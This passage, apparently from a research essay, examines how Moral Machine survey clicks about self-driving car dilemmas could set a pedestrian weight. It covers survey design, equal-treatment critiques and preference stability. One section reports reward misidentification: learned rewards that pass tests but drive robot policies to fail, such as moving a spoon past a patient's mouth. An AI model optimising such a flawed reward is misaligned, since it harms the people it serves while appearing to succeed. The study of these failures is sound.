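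There is a good argument for the published version, because it measures each trait only where the two sides differ in it. But it lowers the average for the pedestrian preference. A sixth of the non-random dilemmas set humans against pets, and most respondents save the humans in these dilemmas whether they are on foot or in the car, so being on foot can change few of the answers. The published ranking cannot show whether the public cares more about gender or about who is in the car, because the two values are close and the way traits are paired can reverse their order. A regulator who wants to know would need dilemmas in which each varies alone.

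### Which mix of dilemmas to average over

The AMCE is an average over the dilemmas in the survey, so it depends on how often each combination of features appears in them. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed conjoint experiments in political science journals and found that 88% of the articles gave every value of an attribute the same probability. This convenient design produces many combinations that are rare in reality. In one experiment on political candidates, two thirds of the invented Republicans were neutral on abortion or supported abortion rights, while the researchers counted three such Republicans among 296 real members of Congress from that party.

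They derive a formula for the error that results. Let $\Delta(z)$ be the effect of a feature when the rest of the dilemma is $z$, let $p(z)$ be how often $z$ comes up in the survey, and let $p^*(z)$ be how often it comes up in the situations the researcher cares about. In simplified form, with $z_0$ as any fixed point of comparison, the gap between the effect in those situations and the effect in the survey is

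$$\text{AMCE}^* - \text{AMCE} = \sum_z \big[\Delta(z) - \Delta(z_0)\big]\big[p^*(z) - p(z)\big]$$

The gap disappears if the feature has the same effect everywhere, or if the survey already has the right mix. In the traffic-light example, $z_0$ represents dilemmas without a signal. A green light then adds 0.40 to the effect of being on foot, and a red light subtracts 0.50. The survey with many red lights has 5 percentage points fewer green lights and 35 points more red ones. The formula gives 0.40 × (−0.05) − 0.50 × 0.35 = −0.195, which is the change from +0.075 to −0.12.

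The candidate experiment shows the same thing with real answers. Its 1,583 respondents each judged ten pairs of candidates. When all attributes were equally likely, being a woman had almost no effect for congressional candidates (−0.09 percentage points). When De la Cuesta and colleagues gave the candidates the attributes of actual members of Congress, the effect was −1.98 points for Republicans and +5.69 points for Democrats. For presidential candidates, the distribution of attributes made little difference, because the effect of gender hardly depended on the other attributes.

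Party alone accounts for less than a fifth of the change for Democratic congressional candidates. The rest comes from many smaller interactions, such as between gender and the candidate's position on defence. Correcting only for the most obvious feature may therefore leave most of the error. In the Moral Machine, that feature is the traffic light, but the effect of being on foot could also depend on whether the dilemma includes children, pets or criminals.

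Analysts can adjust the mix after a survey is over, but the estimates are then less precise. In the researchers' simulations, a survey designed around the real mix would put the effect for Democratic women across both offices between 1.5 and 3.7 points. Adjusting the existing answers gives a range from −0.2 to 5.9, which includes zero.

Nobody knows the right mix of dilemmas for self-driving cars. Awad and colleagues write that the frequency of such dilemmas is extremely hard to estimate, partly because drivers who die in a crash cannot report whether they faced one. The generator is not designed to imitate real accidents, and can produce a scenario in which a car carrying only cats heads towards a crossing full of doctors. Awad and colleagues' weighting by type of signal does not solve this problem, because it gives equal influence to scenarios with no signal, a green signal and a red signal,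 which may not be equally common on real streets.

A developer can avoid part of the difficulty by fitting a model in which the effect of being on foot varies with the light and the characters. The mix of scenarios then affects only how precisely the model estimates each interaction, as long as the model includes the interactions that matter. If it omits them, the mix determines the single pedestrian weight.

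### Correlated features in learned rewards

Many policies learn from human comparisons in two steps. A reward model learns from the comparisons how to score behaviour, and the policy then learns to act in ways that score highly. Robotics researchers have studied what happens when the reward model relies on a feature that merely accompanies what people want.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward does well on test comparisons but a policy that optimises it behaves badly. They generated 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks from a known reward, so that they could check what the model had missed.

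| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Policy's success with the learned reward | Policy's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the robot should bring a spoon close to the patient's mouth. Most of the examples showed the spoon approaching from the front, where its distance to the mouth and its position along a line through the head change together. The reward model learned to reward the spoon's position instead of its distance to the mouth. The learned score therefore keeps rising after the spoon passes the mouth, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The test comparisons did not reveal the mistake because they came from the same kinds of examples.

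Removing irrelevant features helped in the reaching task, where the reward model had rewarded the speed of the robot's joints. It did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which the model needs. Similarly, a car's developer cannot simply delete the feature that records who is on foot.

Hiding a relevant feature did even more damage. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model, the policy's success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy with the same limited view, trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time, so the learned reward caused the failure. A model of accident dilemmas that omits the traffic light has the same defect.

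Later work gave the problem other names and looked for remedies. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats it as a case of causal confusion, in which a model depends on accidental correlations in its training data. A related failure occurs in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right during training, so agents could confuse running right with getting the coin.

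Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, deliberately made size and colour correlate perfectly. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in each task the larger cube always had the same colour. A Bradley–Terry reward model for picking up the cube ranked 98% of the test pairs correctly, but only 54% when the researchers swapped the colours, barely better than guessing. A similar model that took camera images as input fell from 83% to 17%, which means that it had mostly learned the colour. A model for pushing the cube lost almost no accuracy in the version without images.

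Their remedy is to attach a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". The reward model turns the reason into a direction in its internal representation of behaviour, and training requires the difference along that direction to account for the choice. When two tasks were trained together, this raised accuracy on the cube-picking task after the colour swap from 60% to 82%. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. Adding comparisons without reasons improved accuracy only marginally, as expected when every new example repeats the same correlation.

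The Moral Machine could also have asked for reasons. A visitor who wrote "there is a child on the crossing" would have given a reason for the choice, which a click does not. But in Hwang and colleagues' experiment, a computer generated the reasons, and they were always true. The researchers acknowledge that reasons from people may be noisy or costly to collect.

Correlated features can also make the weights misleading even when the policy behaves reasonably. In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated passengers on a motorway and learned how much each one cared about speed, motion sickness and gentle acceleration. The software compared pairs of trips by how much the passenger enjoyed them and fitted three weights, which the table gives as percentages of their total. The formula for enjoyment stayed the same while the researchers varied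 how easily the passenger became sick.

| Passenger | Susceptibility to sickness | Speed | Motion sickness | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Low | 13.5% | 80.6% | 5.9% |
| Bob | High | 55.0% | 2.7% | 42.3% |
| Zoey | Low | 87.4% | 9.3% | 3.2% |
| Zoey | High | 61.0% | 5.9% | 33.1% |

Zoey enjoys speed until her sickness passes a threshold, and then she is miserable. Acceleration does not appear in her formula, yet it gets a third of the weight when she is highly susceptible. Acceleration contributes to sickness, so a penalty on acceleration can explain many of the same choices as a penalty on sickness. Bob dislikes sickness equally in both rows, but anyone who read the weights as his values would conclude that he stops caring about it when he becomes more prone to it.

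Mo and colleagues warn against reading Bob's weights as estimates of his true formula, both because of the correlation and because the car's software measures speed, acceleration and sickness on different scales from the formula. Performance did not show which features mattered either. Models that left out sickness and models that left out acceleration each produced the happiest passengers in four of the nine test settings, and the full model in only one.

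### What randomised scenarios can identify

A developer could also train a policy on records of real driving. In traffic, however, pedestrians tend to be at crossings, where drivers go slowly and expect to stop. The driver is in the car, so a choice that protects the passengers may be the driver's attempt to survive. A recording doesn't show what the same driver would have done if the people on the crossing had been in the back seat.

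The Moral Machine randomly places each group on foot or in the car. Over millions of dilemmas, pedestrians and passengers therefore have the same mix of ages, jobs and group sizes, and Awad and colleagues confirmed that the actual proportions almost match the designed ones. If pedestrians survive more often in scenarios with no signal, their position caused the difference. Records of driving cannot support that conclusion without strong assumptions about what else differs between the two situations.

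Randomising many features at once also has an advantage over changing one at a time. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, which set out the method Awad and colleagues used, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) point out that experiments that change only one feature are slow and may lack realism. People may judge a feature differently when it is the only one they see.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out conditions under which comparisons reveal what causes people's preferences. One is that the comparisons people see must be unrelated to their preferences. Chatbot data often break this condition because users write their own questions. Medical experts, for example, ask specialised questions and like technical answers, so a reward model may wrongly predict what other users want. The Moral Machine meets the condition because visitors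 cannot pick their dilemmas. Data from real driving may break it, since drivers choose their roads and speeds.

Every combination of relevant features must also have some chance of appearing. When features are strongly correlated, researchers need far more data to separate their effects, and when two features always occur together, no amount of data is enough. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend targeted interventions, in which researchers deliberately change the feature in question.

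The Moral Machine breaks this second condition for some features that could affect the preference for sparing pedestrians. Passengers die only by hitting a concrete barrier, and pedestrians die only on a zebra crossing. The 0.10 therefore measures the combined effect of being on foot and these other features. To find out how much of it is due to being on foot, researchers would have to vary the other features, for example by placing the pedestrians on a pavement or having the car fall into a river instead of hitting a wall.

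## What changes when people may choose equal treatment

Even if surveys varied the barriers and crossings, forcing people to choose between two answers could still produce artefacts. *How does the method change what we measure?*, which compares virtual reality with text surveys, points out that most research on such accidents uses this format. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested what people choose when they have a third answer.

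### Three surveys about equal treatment

For their main study, Bigman and Gray recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. They excluded 647 people who failed an attention check, which left 2,352, and randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of the survey. In one version, 1,129 people chose between two rules, such as whether a car should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. In the other, 1,223 people could also say the car should treat the lives of men and women equally.

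The survey covered eight of the Moral Machine's nine dimensions, leaving out humans against pets. Each question named one feature, with no mixed groups of characters, and asked how manufacturers should program self-driving cars in general.

When people had to choose, 87.7% saved women. When they could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did so.

Some people may have chosen the equality answer because it was the only one that did not mention killing, and they thought nobody would die. Bigman and Gray therefore ran another survey, with 843 Americans from Mechanical Turk, and reworded the third answer to say that the car should "decide who to kill and who to save" without considering the person's gender, age or other feature. The table combines figures from their article with others that Paulo and colleagues took from its supplementary tables.

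| Question | Forced choice | Chose "treat equally" | Chose the reworded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men or women | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Children or elderly people | 96.1% save children | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| More or fewer lives | 99.6% save more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

With the new wording, 88.8% also wanted the car to ignore fitness and 84.7% wanted it to ignore social status, but 53.1% preferred to spare people who obey the law.

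In the third survey, 993 Americans chose which of two cars the authorities should allow on the road. One car based its decisions only on structural features of the situation, such as how many people are at risk and whether the car must swerve. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. The car that ignored personal features received 89.9% of the votes.

This result does not apply to the preference for pedestrians, because Bigman and Gray class a person's relation to the vehicle as a structural feature, and respondents could not choose a car that ignored structural features. The question also grouped the personal features together, so a respondent who wanted to save children but objected to ranking people by status had to let the car consider both age and status or neither.

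The main study asked directly about pedestrians and passengers, but Bigman and Gray's article shows the answers in a bar chart without percentages. According to the Moral Machine researchers' reply, equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about the number of lives. More people therefore chose it than chose to favour pedestrians, but with three possible answers, the most common one needs only slightly more than a third of the total. Bigman and Gray describe lawfulness as the only substantial change in the reworded survey, which suggests that equal treatment of pedestrians and passengers remained popular.

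Earlier research also found support for equal treatment. According to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, three of the Moral Machine researchers had surveyed nearly 2,000 people, who said a car should value its occupants and pedestrians equally, although they would rather buy one that put the occupants first.

### How a slight leaning becomes a large effect

Because chance assigned people to the two versions of the main survey, the two groups should have held similar views on average. This makes it possible to estimate what supporters of equal treatment do when they have to pick a side. Let $F$ be the share who save children in the forced choice. When equal treatment is available, let $w$ be the share who still save children and $e$ the share who choose equality. If the extra answer changes nothing else, and $q$ is the share of equality supporters who would save children when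 they had to choose, then

$$F = w + e\,q \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{F - w}{e}$$

For age, $w$ was 22.2%, which gives (96.1 − 22.2) / 77.3, or about 96%. For gender, at most 2.1% of respondents chose to favour women when they could choose equal treatment, so $q$ lies between 87% and 90%. Nearly nine in ten people who wanted the car to treat men and women equally would therefore save the women if they had to choose. If they had picked at random, the forced choice would have split close to 50:50.

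People can lean the same way without caring much. Suppose each respondent leans towards women or men by some number of points, and thinks a car should act on this only if it exceeds 10 points. Of 100 respondents, 88 lean towards women by one point and 12 lean towards men by one point. In a forced choice, 88 choose the women and 12 choose the men, an effect of 0.76. If they may also choose equal treatment, all 100 do, and the effect is zero. The forced choice would give the same result if the 88 had leaned towards women by 50 points.

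A forced choice on a single feature shows how many people prefer each option, but not how strongly they prefer it or whether they want a machine to act on that preference. Bigman and Gray give the example of race, which the Moral Machine left out. If the site had made visitors choose between black and white people, the totals might well have shown a racial bias, but that wouldn't show that the public wants racist cars.

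The Moral Machine is less exposed to this problem than a survey that names one feature at a time. Bigman and Gray write that their forced-choice results closely match the Moral Machine's. The directions of the effects agree, but their sizes are very different. The Moral Machine's gender effect of 0.12 is a split of 56 to 44, compared with 88 to 12 in Bigman and Gray's survey. This is probably because the Moral Machine's groups of men and women could also differ in whether they were crossing legally, whether they were in the car and whether the car would hit them if it didn't swerve. A visitor who leans slightly towards women will often decide by one of these features instead.

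The leaning still matters when the other features are balanced or the visitor doesn't care about them. It can therefore produce a small effect, which a learned policy then applies in every tie. The effect of 0.10 for pedestrians could have arisen this way. Many visitors may have preferred equal treatment and picked the pedestrians only because they had to pick someone.

### The Moral Machine researchers' reply

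*Nature* published the critique together with a response, *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020). Awad and colleagues accept that how people are asked can affect their answers, but argue that this also applies to Bigman and Gray's surveys.

They first object to the wording. Two of the answers in the main survey describe a killing, while "treat equally" sounds entirely positive. That option could just as accurately say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and fewer people would probably choose it. The reworded survey used wording between these extremes, and the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the main survey on half of the questions.

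This is a serious objection to the figures for age and for number of lives, which fell by 16 and 22 points. It matters little for the figure for gender, which fell by five points and stayed above 90%. Some of the drop may also come from a change of respondents rather than from the word "kill", because the main survey used roughly representative samples from two countries and the reworded one used American Mechanical Turk workers.

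They also argue that Moral Machine visitors could express a wish for equality through their choices. Every scenario involved at least two of the nine dimensions, so someone who thought a car should ignore age could decide by something else, such as whether the car had to swerve. If millions of visitors had done this, the age effect would have been close to zero.

The argument is correct about visitors who ignore a feature, since the website assigned the other features at random and these visitors' choices would favour neither side on average. But a person can believe that a car should ignore gender and still use gender to settle a forced choice. Many of Bigman and Gray's respondents apparently did so, since almost all of those who could choose equal treatment did, while a comparable group without that option mostly saved women. An effect above zero therefore doesn't show that visitors rejected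 equal treatment. Awad and colleagues concede that visitors had no way to state a preference for it explicitly.

### What 585,531 users did with the sliders

The reply also contains new data. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors who agreed to help the researchers understand their decisions saw a page with nine sliders, one for each dimension. The age slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and users could put it in the middle to show that age should not count. The middle position had no label, so the wording problem in Bigman and Gray's survey did not arise.

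More than 99% of the people who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave Awad and colleagues data from 585,531 users. The researchers compared the sliders' final positions with the effects from the dilemmas.

| Result | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Strong in the dilemmas and on the sliders | humans over pets, more lives, the young, people crossing legally |
| Weak in the dilemmas, with equality the most common slider position | staying on course, pedestrians, the fit, women |
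| Clear preference in the dilemmas, but equality on the slider | higher social status |

Awad and colleagues conclude that the two methods mostly agree and that only social status shows a clear gap. They suggest that the dilemmas may have revealed an implicit bias against people of low status, and that users would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it.

However, the software started each slider at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices the user had just made, rather than in the middle. People often stay close to a starting value, which psychologists call anchoring. Paulo and colleagues suspect a related effect, in which users do not want to contradict their earlier decisions. They note that many users moved the sliders for age and for number of lives towards the middle, but not all the way.

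Between 190,862 and 581,496 users moved each slider, so for at least one dimension, about two thirds of users kept the position the software had chosen. Awad and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the users who had moved the slider in question, and found the same pattern. This excludes people who left the slider alone, but someone who moved it halfway to the middle may still have stopped there because of where it started.

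Anchoring weakens some of the slider results more than others. For a user who had mostly saved the young, the slider would start near the baby, so anchoring could help explain why the age preference survived. It cannot explain the result for social status, because those users moved away from what their choices had implied. The result for pedestrians falls in between. Few of a user's 13 dilemmas give much information about passengers and pedestrians, so the estimate for each user must have been rough, and many sliders probably started away from the middle. Others would have started near it because the user's choices showed no pattern. Even so, among people who moved this slider, the most common final position was the middle.

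Choosing the middle position may mean "the car must treat both groups equally" or "I have no view on this". It is also the most common position, which can differ from the average. If half of the users chose the middle, 30% favoured pedestrians and 20% favoured passengers, the average could still lean towards pedestrians. The slider results and the effect of 0.10 can therefore both be accurate, but the slider data do not support the idea that most people want the car to give pedestrians priority.

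The users were also Moral Machine visitors who volunteered. A single slider setting cannot show whether a person would choose the same position a month later.

### A general rule or a choice between two groups

The two methods' results differ most on age. Slider responses still showed a strong preference for the young, while a majority in both of Bigman and Gray's surveys wanted the car to ignore age. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may have one stable set of preferences that the methods measure differently, or that their preferences may still be fragmented and inconsistent, so that each method brings out a different part.

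The methods also elicit different judgements. Bigman and Gray asked for a general rule on one feature, which lets people state a principle without giving up another. People may also give the answer that sounds most respectable. Each Moral Machine question describes one accident in which priorities compete. The results therefore show, for instance, how much weight people give to age relative to the number of lives, which separate questions about each feature cannot reveal. But visitors never say that their choice should become a rule for other accidents.

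A developer needs both kinds of information. Deciding whether to use a feature at all means setting a rule for every car, so the policy question is more relevant to that decision. If more than 90% of people want the car to ignore gender, there is little reason to keep a gender weight just because it predicts their clicks. Once the developer has decided which features may count, choices between competing priorities can help set their weights. The surveys do not settle whether age should count, because support for ignoring it varies so much with the wording.

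### What "equally" leaves open

The word "equally" is ambiguous in Bigman and Gray's question about the number of lives. In the main survey, 39.7% of respondents said that the car should treat larger and smaller groups equally. Some may have meant that three people should have the same chance of survival as one, and others that every life counts the same, which is a common reason for saving the three. With more explicit wording, the share fell to 17.9%.

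Later researchers have interpreted equal treatment in different ways. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), an experiment on group discussions with an AI teammate, participants chose between protecting passengers, protecting pedestrians and a rule that treats all lives equally. The researchers describe this last option as randomisation, but participants who chose it may not have been thinking of a random choice.

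Bigman and two co-authors later revised the idea in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025), arguing that impartiality better describes what people want. They take the term from the philosopher Bernard Gert, for whom a choice is impartial if a certain kind of consideration does not influence it. A car is impartial about gender if it would make the same decision with the man and the woman swapped.

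Impartiality in this sense rules out some reasons for a decision but doesn't determine what the car should do, so the car needs a further rule. Suppose it is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man. A random draw gives both the same chance of survival. A rule of always staying on course kills the woman, but only because she is in the way, so it is also impartial. Yet many people would hesitate to say that it treats her equally, since she has no chance of survival. The car could also stay on course in one accident and swerve in the next, alternating each time, or always swerve right.

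Sometimes the car needs more than one rule. In another of their examples, a car is about to hit a mother and her child. It can swerve left and kill only the child, swerve right and kill only the mother, or stay on course and kill both. Saving as many lives as possible requires the car to swerve but doesn't determine which way. A random draw among all three options could kill both needlessly. The car can solve the problem by combining the rules, first excluding the option of staying on course and then picking left or right at random.

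Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman asked 102 participants nine questions to find out which rules people prefer. The questions used three pairs of potential victims (a man or a woman, a doctor or a homeless person, a child or an elderly person), each with three versions of the impartial answer. Every version made clear that someone would die. Overall, participants chose the impartial answer 68% of the time. They chose it 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant a random draw and 61% when it meant alternating.

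Who the potential victims were made a larger difference. Participants chose impartiality in 90% of the answers about gender, 74% of those about status and only 41% of those about age. In the other 59% of the answers about age, they saved the child. With 102 participants, the 41% could be off by up to ten points, but it would still be well below the 61% and 77% in Bigman and Gray's surveys. As the answer options became more explicit about what equal treatment involves, support for it fell steeply for age and hardly at all for gender. Some of the difference may again come from the samples. The best-supported reading is that most people want a car to ignore gender, while many who say it should treat all ages equally will not accept the consequences.

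People sometimes choose equal chances even when this harms more people on average. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, tested this with real money. Students earned an average of €8.70 for a tedious task, and the researchers then put them into groups of four. One student in each group could take away one particular member's earnings, take away the other two members' earnings, or let a computer choose between these outcomes with equal probability. An average of 1.5 people would lose their earnings under the random draw, compared with one under the least harmful choice. Of the 50 students who decided, 46% chose the draw and 48% chose to take one person's earnings.

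Bodenschatz and colleagues considered whether the students who left the choice to the computer were just avoiding responsibility. The students knew they would learn who had lost the money, so they could not use the draw to stay ignorant. In a follow-up, 72 other students rated how moral each decision was, and half gave their highest rating to the random draw. Many people apparently see equal chances as a moral ideal and will accept some extra harm for it, at least when the harm is a few euros.

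### Equal treatment of passengers and pedestrians

The study on impartiality did not cover passengers and pedestrians, for whom the choice of rule matters more than it does for men and women. Over many accidents, men and women are about equally likely to be in the car's way, so a car that always stays on course favours neither. Passengers are never on the crossing in front of the car. If the only way to spare the people on a crossing is to swerve into a wall, a car that always stays on course will save its passengers every time. This problem does not show up in the Moral Machine, because in half of its dilemmas between passengers and pedestrians the barrier is straight ahead and the passengers die unless the car swerves. Developers cannot assume that real roads have the same balance. If they used the study's most popular rule to satisfy the public's wish for equal treatment, they could build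 a car that systematically favours passengers.

Developers also cannot settle the choice between passengers and pedestrians with the simple solution that Bigman and Gray propose for gender, age and class, which is to build cars that ignore these features or fail to detect them. A car has to detect pedestrians to avoid them, and any manoeuvre that protects them at the passengers' expense depends on comparing the risks to each group.

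A random draw does give both groups the same chance. *Equal Chances or Fewer Victims?* (Matros, Bilen and Matros, 2026) reports three experiments on crashes in which a car can save either one life or many. Participants supported a rule that gives passengers and pedestrians a 50:50 chance of survival, and their support persisted when the crash was described differently and when they could choose other probabilities. These experiments provide more direct evidence about passengers and pedestrians than the surveys on gender and age do, and their results are consistent with the most common slider position.

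However, a random draw in every accident would sacrifice the larger group half the time, and 81.6% of the people in Bigman and Gray's reworded survey wanted the car to save more lives. A developer could combine equal treatment with saving more lives by having the car save the larger group and draw at random only when the groups are equal in size. This car would sacrifice the passengers in half of the ties, whereas a policy with a small pedestrian weight learned from the Moral Machine's clicks would sacrifice them in every tie. The clicks cannot show which policy the respondents would prefer, because the website never offered them a random draw.

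## Whether people repeat and endorse their choices

A developer who uses survey answers to set how much weight a car gives pedestrians assumes that the preference behind those answers lasts. The car may still be on the road ten years after the survey. If the same people would have answered differently a week later, the developer has built the car around a temporary preference. People may also repeat a choice reliably and still not want a machine to follow it. Researchers can check whether people repeat their choices by asking the same question on another day, and whether they endorse them by showing them what a model has inferred from their answers.

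### What inconsistent answers do to a weight

Suppose a share $p$ of respondents would spare the pedestrians if everyone answered as they meant to. Each answer has a chance $\varepsilon$ of coming out reversed, because of a slip, a lapse of attention or a mood. The survey then records the share

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

Reversing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of answers multiplies the difference between the two groups' chances of being spared by $1-2\varepsilon$. If 10% of answers are reversed, a difference of 0.10 becomes 0.08. Bradley–Terry weights shrink too, and large weights shrink the most.

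| Intended split | Intended weight | Recorded split | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 0.20 | 54 to 46 | 0.16 |
| 75 to 25 | 1.10 | 70 to 30 | 0.85 |
| 95 to 5 | 2.94 | 86 to 14 | 1.82 |

Random reversals don't change which group is ahead, so the policy still spares the same group in a tie, but they can change the trade-offs between features. In the table, the strongest preference is about fifteen times the weakest before the reversals and about eleven times afterwards, so weak priorities gain influence relative to strong ones.

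Reversals that mostly go in one direction are more dangerous. Suppose respondents are evenly split, and then a news report about a car that killed a pedestrian persuades one in ten of those who would have saved the passengers to switch. The split becomes 55 to 45, a gap as large as the published pedestrian effect. A policy trained on that week's answers would put pedestrians first because of that report.

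### The same kidney patients on another day

In the most detailed retests, participants decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people to judge 60 such pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients' features and swapped the patients between left and right to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

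Three of the six pairs were meant to be easy and three were meant to be hard. In one hard pair, patient A would gain ten years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain twenty years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work after the transplant.

The 52 people analysed in the larger of the two studies gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs, but departed from it 12% to 14% of the time on the hard pairs. Only five people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs. Someone who answered a pair twenty times by tossing a coin would depart from their own more frequent answer about 41% of the time, so the rate on the hard pairs was roughly a third of what chance would produce.

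Carelessness does not explain much of this. A window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer over their unusual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds for the pair described above, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answers. The better explanation is that the choices were close. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights for each person and found that answers varied more when those weights gave the two patients similar scores. When the scores are close, a person may be struggling to decide, or may be indifferent, in which case their view can be stable even though their answers change.

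The choice between equal numbers of passengers and pedestrians is probably close for many people too. Boerstler and colleagues cite a finding by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong that 8% to 20% of participants changed their judgement in dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. If 14% of the Moral Machine's answers about passengers and pedestrians were reversed at random, the recorded effect of 0.10 would correspond to an intended effect of about 0.14. Random inconsistency cannot have created the preference for sparing pedestrians, and may make it look smaller than it is.

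Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, predictions from two models of the same person matched for 80% of pairs on average, compared with 73% for models of two different people. When the researchers generated sets of answers from a fixed rule, predictions from models fitted to different sets matched for only 89% of pairs. About half of the disagreement between a person's sessions therefore arises because 60 answers are too few to identify a rule precisely.

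In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to separate random noise from real changes of mind. They analysed the answers of 404 people who had each completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The true rates may be higher, because 1,410 people started the study and those who stayed were probably more conscientious.

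Some participants gradually relied more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, or become tired and looked for a shortcut. Another 153 people changed both their answers and the importance they gave to different features. A Bradley–Terry model with a neural network, trained on each person's own answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for these people than for the 147 most stable ones. In three of four tests, its error rate for the 153 also grew with the time since training.

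Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should follow changes in people's answers that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but a developer may not be able to tell the two apart from the choices alone. As a partial remedy, *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's views repeatedly over time, so that the learned preferences are more likely to be deeply held. Repeated sampling averages out moods, but it can also mix a first impression with the considered view that replaced it.

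### How people reach a decision

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans as they decided between kidney patients, to learn what recorded choices leave out. Each participant judged three pairs of patients. The researchers took two of these pairs from the earlier retests because people had often changed their answers to them.

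Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot represent. One considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether one child suffers or two. Several cared about time on the waiting list only once a patient approached the five to ten years that people typically survive on dialysis. Two thought child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Others ignored small differences and decided by the most important remaining feature.

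Such rules can make a consistent person look unstable. Suppose someone always prefers a patient with dependents to one without, but does not care how many there are. In one session, most pairs compare a patient with no dependents to a patient with one, and the model learns a large weight per dependent. In the next session, most pairs compare a patient with one dependent to a patient with three, and the weight falls to almost zero. A researcher who compared the two weights would report a change of values, even though the person followed the same rule throughout.

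Four participants changed their minds during the interview, often because they had to give reasons for their opinions. One first said that a patient's future working hours should not matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Six participants expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgements. Many said that assigning weights to features best described their method, but when the interviewers asked for the weights, they could only say which features mattered more.

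The interviews had 20 participants, so they cannot show how common each rule is, and people's explanations may not match how they decided. Still, the interviews give a reason to doubt that each person's answers come from a single stable number.

### Passenger, pedestrian or observer

Moral Machine visitors judge the accident from outside, but people's answers can change when they imagine being involved. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, cite a 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, whose participants approved of cars that minimise the number of deaths but were unwilling to buy one for themselves. These answers are consistent, since a person can believe that all cars should follow a rule and still want an exception for their own family. But a policy could put passengers first if it were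 trained on what people would buy rather than on what they approve of.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, put this dilemma to two versions of GPT-4o, one trained to maximise its own payoff and the other to follow a universal moral rule. Both favoured saving more lives, but only the self-interested version became less willing to buy such a car when family members would be at risk. This fits the idea that self-interest causes the gap, although it is not a replication with human buyers.

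Mayer and colleagues tested the effect of perspective in four online experiments with 1,390 participants in total. They randomly assigned people to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer, showed them simple overhead sketches, and gave them 15 seconds to choose whom the car should sacrifice.

In all four experiments, people who imagined being the pedestrian were the most willing to sacrifice the passengers, and people who imagined being a passenger were the least willing. With one life on each side, most participants, including most observers, would sacrifice the passenger, but in one experiment those in the passenger's role did not. As the numbers became more unequal, people in every role increasingly chose to save the larger group, even when that meant sacrificing themselves.

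Observers in these experiments favoured the pedestrian in drawings unrelated to the Moral Machine's, so the preference is unlikely to come only from the details of that website's pictures. But like the Moral Machine, the experiments forced a choice between two options, and most participants were German. A developer who recruited future passengers instead of observers would probably get a policy that gives pedestrians less weight, and perhaps one that favours passengers.

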